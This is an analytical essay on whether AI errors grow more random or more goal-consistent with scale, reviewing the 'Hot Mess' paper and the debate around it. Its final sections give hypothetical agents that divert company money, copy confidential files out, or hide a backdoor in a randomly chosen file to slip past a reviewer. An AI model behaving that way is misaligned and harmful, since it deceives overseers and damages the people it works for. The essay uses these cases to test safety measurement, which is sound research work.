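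The published figures do not show whether real models follow this pattern. Shen and Yao do not report how much of the total error comes from questions where the vote fails, and Hägele and colleagues do not separate those questions from the rest. But Hägele and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could separate the questions for the Qwen3 models, which answered with letters, and measure how concentrated the wrong answers are at each reasoning length.

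This would also help explain why the variance share rises with reasoning length. Where the majority is wrong, the KL share is about $1/(1-p)-k$. If $k$ falls as reasoning gets longer, the errors are becoming less alike. If $k$ stays the same, the model is still making one main error on each of these questions, and the higher share comes from how often it answers correctly.

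## Comparisons across model sizes

Larger models usually answer more questions correctly than smaller ones of the same kind. If variance falls faster than bias as models get larger, the remaining errors become more consistent, as the paperclip story predicts. If bias falls faster, the remaining errors look more like accidents. Hägele and colleagues tested which happens by comparing Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The models have the same architecture and all reason before they answer, so they differ mainly in size.

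The team sorted the MMLU and GPQA questions by the 32-billion-parameter model's average reasoning length, then divided them into groups of equal size. The 5,700 MMLU questions made five groups of 1,140. Every model answered the same questions in each group, so differences between model sizes cannot come from differences in the questions. Reasoning length is a reasonable measure of difficulty here because it correlated across model sizes and accuracy fell as it increased.

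### Power laws for bias and variance

The prediction error of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. Doubling the number of parameters divides the error by about the same factor, however large the model already is. Hägele and colleagues fitted separate power laws to bias and variance. If $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $B_1$ and $V_1$ are the bias and variance of a model with one billion, then

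$$B(N)=B_1N^{-a},\qquad V(N)=V_1N^{-b}$$

As before, "bias" is the squared distance. Dividing the variance by the total error gives

$$\text{variance share}=\frac{V_1N^{-b}}{B_1N^{-a}+V_1N^{-b}}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{B_1}{V_1}N^{\,b-a}}$$

If $b$ is smaller than $a$, the power of $N$ in the last expression shrinks toward zero as the model grows, and the share approaches 1. If $b$ is larger than $a$, that power grows without limit and the share approaches 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the share is the same at every model size.

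Suppose a model with one billion parameters has a bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, and that bias falls as models grow, with an exponent of $a=0.3$. The table compares two cases, one where variance falls more slowly than bias and one where it falls faster.

| Parameters | Bias | Variance if $b=0.2$ | Variance share | Variance if $b=0.4$ | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
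| 32 billion | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.076 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The share changes slowly when the exponents are this close. With $b=0.2$, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the ratio of variance to bias by only 1.26. The share would reach 0.9 at about $2\times10^{20}$ parameters, when the total error would have fallen to 0.002. A fitted $b$ slightly below $a$ therefore provides little information about any model people could build, even though the share tends to 1 in theory.

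The exponents also depend on how bias and variance are defined, regardless of how a model fails. On a single pass/fail task, the bias is the square of the failure rate, while the variance is close to the failure rate when failures are rare. If the failure rate falls as a power of model size, the bias exponent $a$ is then about twice the variance exponent $b$, and the variance share rises toward 1 as models grow.

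### Results for Qwen3

Larger models were more accurate in every group, and performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell steeply on easy questions but much more slowly on hard ones. The variance share therefore declined with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They found the same pattern on GPQA.

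The decline in variance share on easy questions is surprising, because the share should rise if a model improves evenly across questions. Larger models must have barely improved on some questions, still getting them wrong in the same way on most attempts. This fits Shen and Yao's finding that wrong answers are more concentrated in larger models. But faulty answer keys would also lower the share. Suppose 2 of 100 easy questions have the wrong key, and a small and a large model both always give the true answer to these two and are marked wrong. On the other 98, the small model is right 80% of the time and the large one 98%. With pass/fail scoring, the variance share across all 100 questions is 0.73 for the small model and 0.49 for the large one, although it rises from 0.80 to 0.98 on every question with a correct key.

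Variance may also fall slowly on hard questions partly because of how it is calculated. If a model's pass rate on a task rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9 as it grows, its variance goes from 0.09 to 0.25 and back to 0.09, while its bias falls from 0.81 to 0.25 to 0.01. A straight line fitted to these variances would be flat. Variance cannot start to fall until a model gets a question right about half the time, which small models may be far from doing on the hardest questions. On multiple-choice tests, however, a small model that guesses among the options already has a high variance.

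Sorting the questions by the 32-billion-parameter model's own reasoning length could exaggerate the contrast between the easy and hard groups. Many questions that are difficult for that model in particular end up in the hardest group, where they make it look worse than its size would suggest. Questions that it finds unusually easy make it look better in the easiest group. Since variance increases more steeply than bias with reasoning length, this selection would make variance decline less with model size on hard questions and more on easy ones, which is the pattern in the data. The correlation of reasoning lengths across model sizes limits this effect. Researchers could measure it by regrouping the questions according to another model family's reasoning lengths.

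### Gemma3 and Llama3

Hägele and colleagues repeated the analysis with two older families, Gemma3 from Google and Llama3 from Meta. These are not reasoning models, so the team had to prompt them to work step by step. Both families' accuracy also improved strongly with size. On the hardest MMLU questions, the variance share rose with size for Gemma3 but not for Llama3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise for both. RobertM pointed out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that Gemma3's share fell with size in the other four groups.

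With Qwen3 included, the share on the hardest questions trended upward with model size in five of six combinations of family and test. If each trend were equally likely to go up or down, at least five of the six would go up about 11% of the time. Some of the rises were slight, and the six results are not independent because the three families answered the same questions. This is modest evidence that the share rises with size on hard questions, and somewhat better evidence that it doesn't fall.

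Two features of the setup make the older families' results harder to interpret. On GPQA, Gemma3 and Llama3 tended to copy the example questions in the prompt, which contained no reasoning, so the team removed the examples. Their variance therefore comes only from random draws, while Qwen3's also includes the effect of changing the examples. Gemma3 and Llama3 also sometimes gave unreadable answers, which the team scored as giving every option equal probability, so a model that never gave a readable answer would have no variance. If smaller models give more unreadable answers, part of the change with size reflects better formatting.

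Another limitation is that the comparison includes only four sizes of Gemma3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, so one unusual model can tilt the fitted line up or down. More samples per question would not help much with this. A useful check would be to resample the questions, refit both exponents each time and report a range for $a-b$. Separate error bars for the two exponents would not show how certain their difference is, because bias and variance come from the same answers.

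### Reasoning length and size as predictors

Hägele and colleagues also compared how well reasoning length and model size predict the variance share. They used a regression on logarithms, which in its simplest form assumes that

$$\text{variance share}\approx c\,L^{\alpha}N^{\beta}$$

where $L$ is a group's average reasoning length, $N$ is the model's size, and $c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. On both GPQA and MMLU, the share changed much more with length than with size. The larger Qwen3 models did not reason for significantly longer or shorter than the smaller ones, so differences in length were not hiding an effect of size.

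A formula like this can understate the effect of size. It has a single exponent for size, but the share fell with size on easy questions and stayed flat or rose on the hardest. If the true exponent is −0.1 for half the questions and +0.1 for the other half, the fitted exponent will be close to zero. Letting the exponent for size vary with reasoning length would avoid this. On GPQA, though, the small effect of size seems to be real, since Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same share at a given reasoning length.

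The regression also cannot show that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, because reasoning length varies mostly between questions. The variance share may depend more on the questions in a test than on which Qwen3 model is tested.

### The dispute over how to report the results

According to the paper's abstract, the effect of size depends on the experiment, and "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". RobertM accepts this as technically true but calls it selective, because in most of the experiments the consistency of errors either stayed the same or increased with size. RobertM's post first claimed that consistency increased in almost every experiment, but RobertM softened this after a commenter, David Johnston, objected. The post lists as exceptions Gemma3 on both tests and an experiment in which the team trained its own very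 small models. RobertM dismisses Qwen3's upward trends as noise.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance is hard to judge because it depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He pointed to the paper's summary figure, which covers three settings. The survey of human opinion from his 2023 essay and the experiment with small models both show a clear positive relation between intelligence and the variance share. The results for Qwen3 on MMLU, the only setting that measures existing language models, are mixed. Although two of the three settings show a positive relation, he concluded only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent on fixed tasks.

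The survey should not count toward a claim about the share of error due to variance. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group considered, among other things, how well an entity's behavior can be explained as pursuing a single fixed goal. Within each category, including AI models, entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. But the raters judged behavior in general, not whether an entity repeats its mistakes. A large company, for example, may have many conflicting goals and still mishandle every complaint in the same way.

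Without the survey, the evidence supports the claim that size doesn't reliably reduce the variance share, but not that larger language models usually have a higher one. The paper uses both "sometimes" and "often" to describe how frequently larger systems are more incoherent, and "sometimes" is more accurate for language models. Their variance share fell with size on easy questions, and where it rose, the rise was small or noisy. The small-model experiment supports a rising share more clearly, but its result may not apply to ordinary language models.

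RobertM also overstates one point. The original blog post said that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems, and RobertM writes that the paper's evidence actively contradicts this. The evidence doesn't contradict it, because the share failed to fall on the hardest questions in five of the six combinations. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues accurately call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". But they also removed the reference to hard problems from the disputed sentence, so it now covers easy questions too. Larger Qwen3 models did have a lower share on easy questions, so the original wording was more precise on this point.

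### Size as a measure of capability

Hägele and colleagues call size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence". In their tests of Qwen3 models, accuracy rose noticeably faster with size in versions with reasoning switched on than in base models, which have only learned to predict text, or in models trained to follow instructions. The same increase in parameters can therefore produce different gains in capability, depending on training. The team attributes the faster improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. However, the base and instruction-following models had to answer without writing anything first, so the comparison also includes the benefit of working through a problem before answering.

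Comparisons between models from different companies are no clearer. Johnston noted in the LessWrong discussion that Claude Sonnet 4's errors were more consistent than those of o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less consistent on others. These models also differ in their training and how they use their reasoning budgets, so even a clear ranking would not isolate the effect of capability.

Comparisons between model generations come closer to measuring capability than comparisons between sizes, because developers change size, data and training together. GPT-5 had a higher variance share than GPT-4o on GAIA, and newer models also had higher variance shares in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. But the newer models also failed less often, which by itself tends to raise the variance share when results are scored pass/fail, so these results don't show that newer models fail differently.

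Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with difficulty groups on a model family released in 2026. A repetition should compare several generations on the same questions, with at least 30 samples each, and report bias, variance and accuracy for every group. The questions would need to be hard enough that the newest models make a useful number of errors.

### A different split from 2026

The closest new evidence on size uses another definition of bias and variance. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared Qwen3 models with a larger reference model, one token at a time. For each candidate token $x$ at a position in a text, let $p_M(x)$ be the probability from the model and $p_O(x)$ the one from the reference model. Their disagreement is

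$$\delta(x)=\ln p_M(x)-\ln p_O(x)$$

Averaging over the tokens that the model might choose, weighted by its own probabilities, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{variance}}$$

The bias is the square of the average disagreement, and the variance measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the candidate tokens. Both shrank as models grew, but the bias shrank faster, so variance's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. Chakrabarti calculated these figures on 14,629 tokens from 58 biographies, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the reference.

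This resembles the result of Hägele and colleagues on the hardest questions, but the two measures can behave very differently. Chakrabarti's measure does not require repeated answers, and it measures error against another model's probabilities rather than the truth. If that reference model has a misconception, a smaller model that shares it shows no error.

Part of the rise in this measure also follows from the mathematics. When two sets of probabilities are nearly equal, the KL divergence between them is about half the variance of $\delta$. If the variance is 0.2, the KL divergence is about 0.1, its square is 0.01, and variance makes up 95% of the total. Because the bias term is the square of the KL divergence, it shrinks faster than the variance as a model approaches the reference, so any model close enough to the reference has a share near 1. The 14-billion-parameter model is closer to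 the reference than the smallest one, and its share would probably be higher for that reason alone. The measured shares are far below 95%, probably because a minority of positions with large disagreements dominate the averages.

Chakrabarti also found that mistakes within one response become more closely linked as models grow. In long factual answers, the smallest Qwen3 model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because it already made unsupported claims 74% of the time after supported ones, compared with 29% for the larger model. But the odds ratio, which has no such ceiling, also rises, from about 1.4 to 2.4. Larger models can therefore make fewer mistakes overall while the mistakes in a single response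 depend more on one another. A variance share computed from final answers doesn't measure this kind of consistency.

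## Why variance might grow over long tasks, and a test on small models

The variance share depends more on how long a model reasons or acts than on how large the model is. Hägele and colleagues did not test why, but they suggest that random errors add up over many steps unless something corrects them, and that a language model has no built-in tendency to move toward a fixed goal. They also trained very small models on an artificial task whose goal and correct steps are known exactly.

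### How errors build up

Suppose each step of a task adds a random error that averages zero and has variance $s^2$, independent of the errors before it. Each step also multiplies the error left over from earlier steps by a factor $r$. If $e_t$ is the error after $t$ steps and $\xi_t$ is the new random error, then

$$e_t=r\,e_{t-1}+\xi_t$$

With $r=1$, nothing corrects past errors. The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance after $t$ steps is $ts^2$. If $r$ is below 1, each step removes part of the old error, and the variance levels off at

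$$\frac{s^2}{1-r^2}$$

At this level, each step removes as much variance as it adds. The table shows the variance for $s=1$.

| Factor $r$ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 43.5 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Even a weak correction greatly reduces variance on long tasks. Removing 1% of the old error at each step reduces the variance after 1,000 steps from 1,000 to about 50. If mistakes instead make later ones worse, so that the old error grows by 1% at each step ($r=1.01$), the variance reaches about 22 billion.

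Hägele and colleagues expect agents to have trouble correcting their errors because agents often cannot undo their actions. But an agent can sometimes correct an error without undoing the action that caused it. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road can steer back without returning to the start, and a coding agent that breaks a test can read the error message and repair the code. Variance therefore grows more slowly when an agent can notice and compensate for a larger fraction of its mistakes.

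Growing variance also does not imply a growing variance share, because consistent errors accumulate too. Suppose each step adds a small error $m$ that always points in the same direction. Without correction, the average error after $t$ steps is $tm$, so the bias is $t^2m^2$ while the variance is only $ts^2$. This gives

$$\text{variance share}=\frac{ts^2}{ts^2+t^2m^2}=\frac{1}{1+t\,m^2/s^2}$$

If $s=1$ and $m=0.1$, variance's share of the error is 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.50 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. A bias that is barely noticeable in a single step eventually accounts for most of the error. Correction limits this effect but doesn't reverse it. With $r=0.9$, variance's share falls from 0.99 after the first step to 0.84 in the long run.

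Variance's share of the error does rise with length if the bias is present from the start and stays constant, for example because the model misread the task. With a constant bias of 10 and uncorrected random errors with $s=1$, the share rises from 0.09 after one step to 0.50 after 10 and 0.91 after 100. The share can also stay high if the errors within a run are linked. An agent that picks one of several approaches at random and sticks with it may repeat the same kind of error at every later step, while another run repeats a different kind. The variance between runs then grows with $t^2$, as fast as the bias. Chakrabarti found that mistakes within a response are linked, and more closely in larger models, which makes this case more realistic than independent errors.

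For pass/fail tasks, independent mistakes can lower the variance share as tasks get longer. If every step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the pass rate after $t$ steps is $0.99^t$, and on a single task the variance share equals the pass rate. Both are 0.90 for a task with 10 steps, 0.37 for one with 100 and below 0.01 for one with 500. Long runs may fail in many different ways, but every failure gets the same score. On SWE-bench, where every unit test either passes or fails, the variance share rose with the number of actions, so something other than independent fatal mistakes must have contributed.

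### Language models as dynamical systems

The other reason is Hägele and colleagues' argument that language models are dynamical systems by nature and act as optimizers only if training makes them do so. A dynamical system is anything that moves from one state to the next according to a rule, like a swinging pendulum. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each new token changes it. An optimizer is a dynamical system whose steps reduce some fixed quantity, called the loss.

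Hägele and colleagues support this by observing that, among all dynamical systems, those that act as optimizers of a fixed loss have "measure zero". A line on a dartboard has measure zero because it has no area, so a randomly thrown point has no chance of landing on it. Their blog post adds that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension is divided into 10 intervals, there are 10,000 regions in four dimensions and 10 billion in ten, and the system has to move in a suitable direction in every region. They expect these constraints to become harder to meet as models gain capabilities, because the range of possible states and actions also grows.

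*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the measure-zero claim vacuous and quotes a rebuttal from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude answered that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models write grammatical English. Developers train a model toward useful, goal-directed behavior rather than picking a system at random from all possible ones.

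Sohl-Dickstein agreed with this answer and said it was his point. He argued that almost every interesting property of a dynamical system has measure zero, so developers have to work to produce each of them, including coherent optimization.

This makes the argument easier to defend but also much weaker. Pursuing exactly the goal developers intended also has measure zero, so the argument gives no reason to expect a model to acquire the right goal before it becomes a reliable optimizer. Hägele and colleagues concede in their blog post that it is unclear which of the two will be more robust as models grow.

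The number of constraints is also a poor guide to how hard a behavior is to learn. The rule "always move in the direction in which the loss falls fastest" is short and satisfies the constraints in any number of dimensions, and a model that learns it doesn't have to learn every region separately. The measure-zero claim applies only to exact optimizers. If a system moves roughly downhill at most steps, it will usually still do so after a small change to its rule, so approximate optimizers are not a set of measure zero. An approximate optimizer could still do a lot of harm in pursuit of a goal.

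RobertM also objected that AI companies are already making the considerable effort that Hägele and colleagues say is necessary. The companies want systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods, and he equates such systems with coherent optimizers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this confuses the total error with its composition, because the companies work hard to reduce errors but put no meaningful pressure on the split between bias and variance. A model trained to zero loss would be a perfect optimizer and would also fit the training goal perfectly, so the dispute is about the errors that remain before that point.

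The error rate is distinct from the split between bias and variance, but pressure to lower the rate can still change the split. In the step model, completing longer tasks at the same accuracy requires smaller random errors or better correction. Either one reduces variance, so variance makes up a smaller share of the error unless bias shrinks by at least the same proportion.

### Training models to imitate an optimizer

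To compare how quickly models learn the right goal and how quickly they learn to pursue it reliably, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to copy a simple optimizer. The optimizer had to find the lowest point of a quadratic function of four numbers:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A\,(x-b)$$

The function is lowest at $b$, and the matrix $A$ determines how steeply it rises in each direction. The team chose $A$ at random with a condition number of 50, so the function curves 50 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its gentlest. With two variables instead of four, its graph would look like a long, narrow valley.

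The optimizer used steepest descent with a fixed step length. At every step, it moved a distance of 0.005 in the direction in which the function falls fastest:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.005\,\frac{\nabla f(x_t)}{\|\nabla f(x_t)\|}$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest ascent. The team ran this optimizer for 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points around the minimum, which produced about 80 million pairs of a position and the step that followed it. They held back 10% of the runs to check the models' predictions. They wrote the numbers as signs and digits, one token each, so the transformers learned by predicting the next token, as language models do. The smallest transformer had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million.

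During training, the model's inputs were always positions that the real optimizer had visited. In the test, they came from the model's own predictions, so its errors carried over into later steps. Starting from each of 4,096 points, the model predicted a step, a program added the step to the position, and the model received only the new position. This continued for 2,048 steps. The team then measured the squared distance from each final point to the minimum, weighted by the matrix $A$. This distance equals twice the value of $f$.

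The models' next-token error fell as a power law with size, as it does in language models. Larger models followed the optimizer's path for longer, and the largest copied it almost perfectly in the paper's example. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up a larger share of the error in larger models. This share also rose during a run in models of every size, but in the smaller ones it levelled off at a lower value after they lost the correct path and stagnated. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to maintain long, coherent sequences of actions.

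### Variance without random sampling

The team ran the models at a temperature of zero, and each prediction depended only on the current position, so a model that starts twice from the same point ends at the same point both times. The variance in this experiment therefore does not come from repeated attempts at the same task. By the definition applied to language models, the variance is zero and all of the error is bias, whatever the model's size.

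Runs of a model differ only in their starting points, so variance can only be measured across starting points. This means splitting the squared error of the runs' final points into bias and variance in the usual way, with the minimum $b$ as the target.

This is reasonable to measure because a system with a steady goal should reach the same place from any starting point. A large bias means the runs miss in a common direction, and a large variance means the result depends on where a run began. But reaching the same place from different starting points is a different property from giving the same answer twice, and a model can have either one without the other.

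For the same reason, the experiment does not test whether random step errors accumulate. If a model makes a mistake at a given position, it makes the same mistake every time it gets there. The task also has correction built in, since the model receives its exact position before each step and the right move from any position leads downhill. An agent that has forgotten an instruction or deleted a file has a harder time recovering.

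### The optimizer's own variance share

A model that copied the optimizer perfectly would still have some error, because the optimizer never comes to rest. Its steps are always 0.005 long, so near the minimum it moves back and forth across it. For example, in one dimension with the minimum at 0, an optimizer that starts at 1.002 reaches 0.002 after 200 steps, then alternates between −0.003 and 0.002. If it starts at 0.999, it ends up alternating between 0.004 and −0.001. After 2,048 steps, the first run is at 0.002 and the second at −0.001.

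The final points of many such runs lie on both sides of the minimum, and their average is almost exactly the minimum, so the optimizer's remaining error is nearly all variance. The next table shows the optimizer's progress from starting points spread evenly between 1 and 2.

| Steps taken | Positions of the runs | Bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 2.25 | 0.083 | 0.04 |
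| 100 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 300 | about 0 to 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.63 |
| 2,048 | −0.005 to 0.005 | 0 | 0.000008 | 1.00 |

A flawless optimizer's error is thus almost all bias at the start and all variance at the end, even though the optimizer never becomes less coherent. The bias disappears because the runs reach their goal, and the small remaining variance comes from the fixed step length.

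The same happens in four dimensions. After moving along the valley, the optimizer ends up jumping between two points 0.005 apart, on opposite sides of the minimum in the steepest direction. Its side after 2,048 steps depends on where it started, so most of its error is again variance.

This could explain both main results. Variance's share of the error would rise during a run because the model approaches the minimum, and it would be higher for larger models because they copy the optimizer better. A small model that stalls before reaching the minimum would keep some of its bias, which fits the lower plateau that Hägele and colleagues describe.

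The numbers depend on where the runs start. If the starting points are spread evenly around the minimum, their average is the minimum, so variance's share of the error is close to 1 before the first step. It would stay close to 1 for the real optimizer, because two runs that start at mirror-image points follow mirror-image paths. Even a model that never moved would have almost no bias, despite having learned nothing about the objective. Since the reported share rises during the runs, the starting points probably lay more to one side, unless the team's calculation differs from the description in the paper. Checking the released code could settle this.

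The size of the models' variance also affects how much of the result the optimizer's own behavior explains. If the larger models end up with about as much variance as the optimizer, the high share of variance in their error mostly reflects successful imitation. If they have thousands of times as much, most of it must come from errors in the copying, and the claim that they are unreliable optimizers would be better supported. A simple check is to run the real optimizer from the same 4,096 starting points and report its bias and variance next to those of the models. One could also measure each model's distance from the point where the real optimizer ends up, instead of from the minimum, so that a perfect copy would have no error.

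### Inability or a different aim

RobertM also objects, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a lack of propensity. The small models miss the minimum because they can't compute the steps accurately enough, and clearly not because they are misaligned and aiming for something else. RobertM concludes that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems.

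Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing. He wrote that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability can cause, and asked whether RobertM meant "intention". Inability and a different aim are hard to tell apart from behavior alone, because a small model that stalls near the same wrong point from many directions looks like a system that is trying to get there. But as models improve, more capacity should remove an error caused by inability, while a system with a different aim would use the extra capacity to pursue that aim more accurately.

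David Johnston thought that RobertM had missed the key result, which is how fast bias falls relative to variance. If bias falls faster, that is broadly evidence that models learn the right target before they become good general-purpose optimizers. Johnston was not sure how well the experiment tests this.

His reply would be convincing if bias and variance fell differently depending on what a model learned first. A model that learned to optimize well before it learned the right target would reliably descend to the wrong place, so it would have large bias and little variance. Finding such a stage at intermediate sizes would count against Hägele and colleagues, and not finding it would count slightly in their favor. But any model that learns to copy this optimizer well must end up with little bias and some variance, whichever skill it learned first. The faster fall in bias is therefore weak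 evidence about the order.

The training data also make a wrong target unlikely. Every example shows a step toward the same minimum, so no other goal fits the data equally well. In a case Johnston mentioned, another goal did fit, and an agent trained on a platform game learned to move right instead of pursuing the coin it was supposed to get. Researchers could add a similar ambiguity to the optimizer experiment by giving the model a marker that sits at the minimum throughout training, then moving the marker elsewhere for the test. If the model reliably went to the marker, its bias would come from its aim, and repeating the test with larger models would show whether that kind of bias also shrinks with size. Sampling the tokens at random and running each starting point many times would separate variance between attempts from variance between starting points.

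## Whether high variance shows that a system lacks a coherent goal

The optimizer experiment had a goal that the researchers chose. Nobody knows what goals an ordinary language model has, if it has any, so Hägele and colleagues infer them from its failures. They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and won't correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. As an argument, this has three steps:

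1. A system with a stable wrong goal fails the same way every time.
2. On hard tasks, models' failures differ between runs.
3. These failures therefore do not come from a stable wrong goal.

The conclusion would follow if both premises held without exception. Both have exceptions, but that alone doesn't make the argument worthless. Discussing a different argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) similarly says that a consideration can matter by making a behavior more or less likely, even if it doesn't rule anything out.

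Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a stable wrong goal. If 30% of models with such a goal would show high variance, compared with 90% of models without one, then observing high variance lowers the chance to about 8%. If 85% of models with such a goal would show high variance, and the other figure stays at 90%, the chance falls only to about 19%. The dispute is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

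### Three kinds of consistency

In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had studied. The researcher also listed two properties that matter for alignment but that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are highly correlated.

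The difference is easiest to see with an agent that pays 100 invoices per run, ten from each of ten suppliers. Each invoice it pays twice counts as an error.

| Agent's behavior | Error | Variance share | If it pays one invoice twice, chance that it does the same with another from that supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays each invoice twice with a 10% chance | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Pays each invoice twice with a 1% chance | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
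| Picks one supplier at random in each run and pays all its invoices twice | 0.10 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Pays the same supplier's invoices twice in every run | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |

The agents in the first and third rows have the same error and the same variance share. But anyone who saw a single run of the third-row agent would have good reason to suspect favoritism in that run. Its behavior serves one aim within each run and no particular aim across runs. The variance share only reflects consistency across runs, so it can't distinguish this agent from one that makes scattered slips.

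The researcher promised clearer wording and granted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team then replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the abstract's statement about how it changes with model scale. They also changed the blog post's heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". According to Sohl-Dickstein, the post now explicitly distinguishes the measure from how total error changes with capability and from how consistent a model's successful runs are.

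The new term fixes only part of the problem. The revised abstract still calls larger models "more incoherent" in several settings, and still predicts from the measurement that AI systems are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. One commenter compared the original wording to researchers' habit of naming a program after a familiar mental trait and then reporting findings about the trait, which the essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* criticized in 1976. A better name prevents readers from making this mistake by accident, but inferring the absence of a goal from inconsistent errors still requires an argument.

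Other commenters thought that critics of the study also conflated different ideas. One suggested "relative coherence" for how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to put many things together. Google probably has less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. Neither term refers to repeating the same error, so a finding about the share of error due to variance doesn't settle whether either kind of coherence rises with intelligence.

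### A stable goal can produce varied failures

A system that pursues a wrong goal in only some of its runs can have high variance. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 90% of runs but sends company money to one particular outside account in the other 10%. If each theft scores 1 and each honest run scores 0, the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09 and the variance share is 0.9. By this measure the agent's failures are mostly "incoherent", even though they all serve the same aim.

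A more detailed score might help. A researcher could treat every possible outcome as a separate option, as on a multiple-choice test, and compare this agent with one that makes a different unintentional mistake each time it fails.

| What happens in the 10% of runs that fail | Pass/fail share | Brier share | KL share | Chance that two failures have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the same account | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 100% |
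| A different mistake each time | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | about 0% |

The detailed score barely helps, because most of the variance comes from the difference between success and failure. Under the Brier score, the variance share for identical failures differs from the share for completely different ones by at most half the failure rate, or 0.05 for an agent that fails 10% of the time. So for a fairly reliable system, the variance share contains almost no information about whether the failures have a common aim. The last column of the table does contain this information, and researchers can compute it from the same runs by comparing the failures with one another.

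Comparing failures requires more than the usual 30 runs. At a failure rate of 10%, 30 runs have an 18% chance of producing fewer than two failures, which is too few to compare. At 1%, the chance is 96%.

Limited ability can also make a system with a stable goal look erratic. Suppose an agent tries in every run to copy confidential files to an outside server but succeeds in only 20% of them. If each successful copy counts as an error, the squared bias is 0.04, the variance is 0.16 and the variance share is 0.8. If a more skilled version succeeds 95% of the time, the share falls to 0.05, although its goal is the same. So the premise that a stable wrong goal leads to identical failures holds only for a system that reliably achieves its goal.

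In other cases, a system can best reach its goal by varying its behavior. For example, a coding agent might want to hide a backdoor, a secret way into a program, from a reviewer who has time to inspect only one of the program's ten files. A reviewer who learned that the agent always used the same file would catch it every time, but picking a file at random cuts the agent's chance of being caught to 10%. The random agent's error has a Brier variance share of 0.45 and a KL share of 0.82 when scored by which file contains the backdoor, but both shares are 0 when it is scored by whether the program contains a backdoor at all.

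Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can avoid being exploited only by choosing each move at random with equal probability. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, built a game for language models in which the equilibrium strategy, the one that neither player can improve on alone, is to choose as randomly as possible. Yang notes that earlier work often confused deciding to randomize with being able to produce random choices. The variance share does not separate the two either, since a model that varies its moves on purpose can get the same score as one whose moves vary only because the software draws its tokens at random.

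A LessWrong commenter objected that the measure would class every optimal player of such games as highly incoherent. This is true if one scores the moves, which is a poor choice, but not if one scores results over a long match. Over 900 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, an optimal player's moves vary as much as possible, but its average score per round, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, will usually be within about 0.03 of zero.

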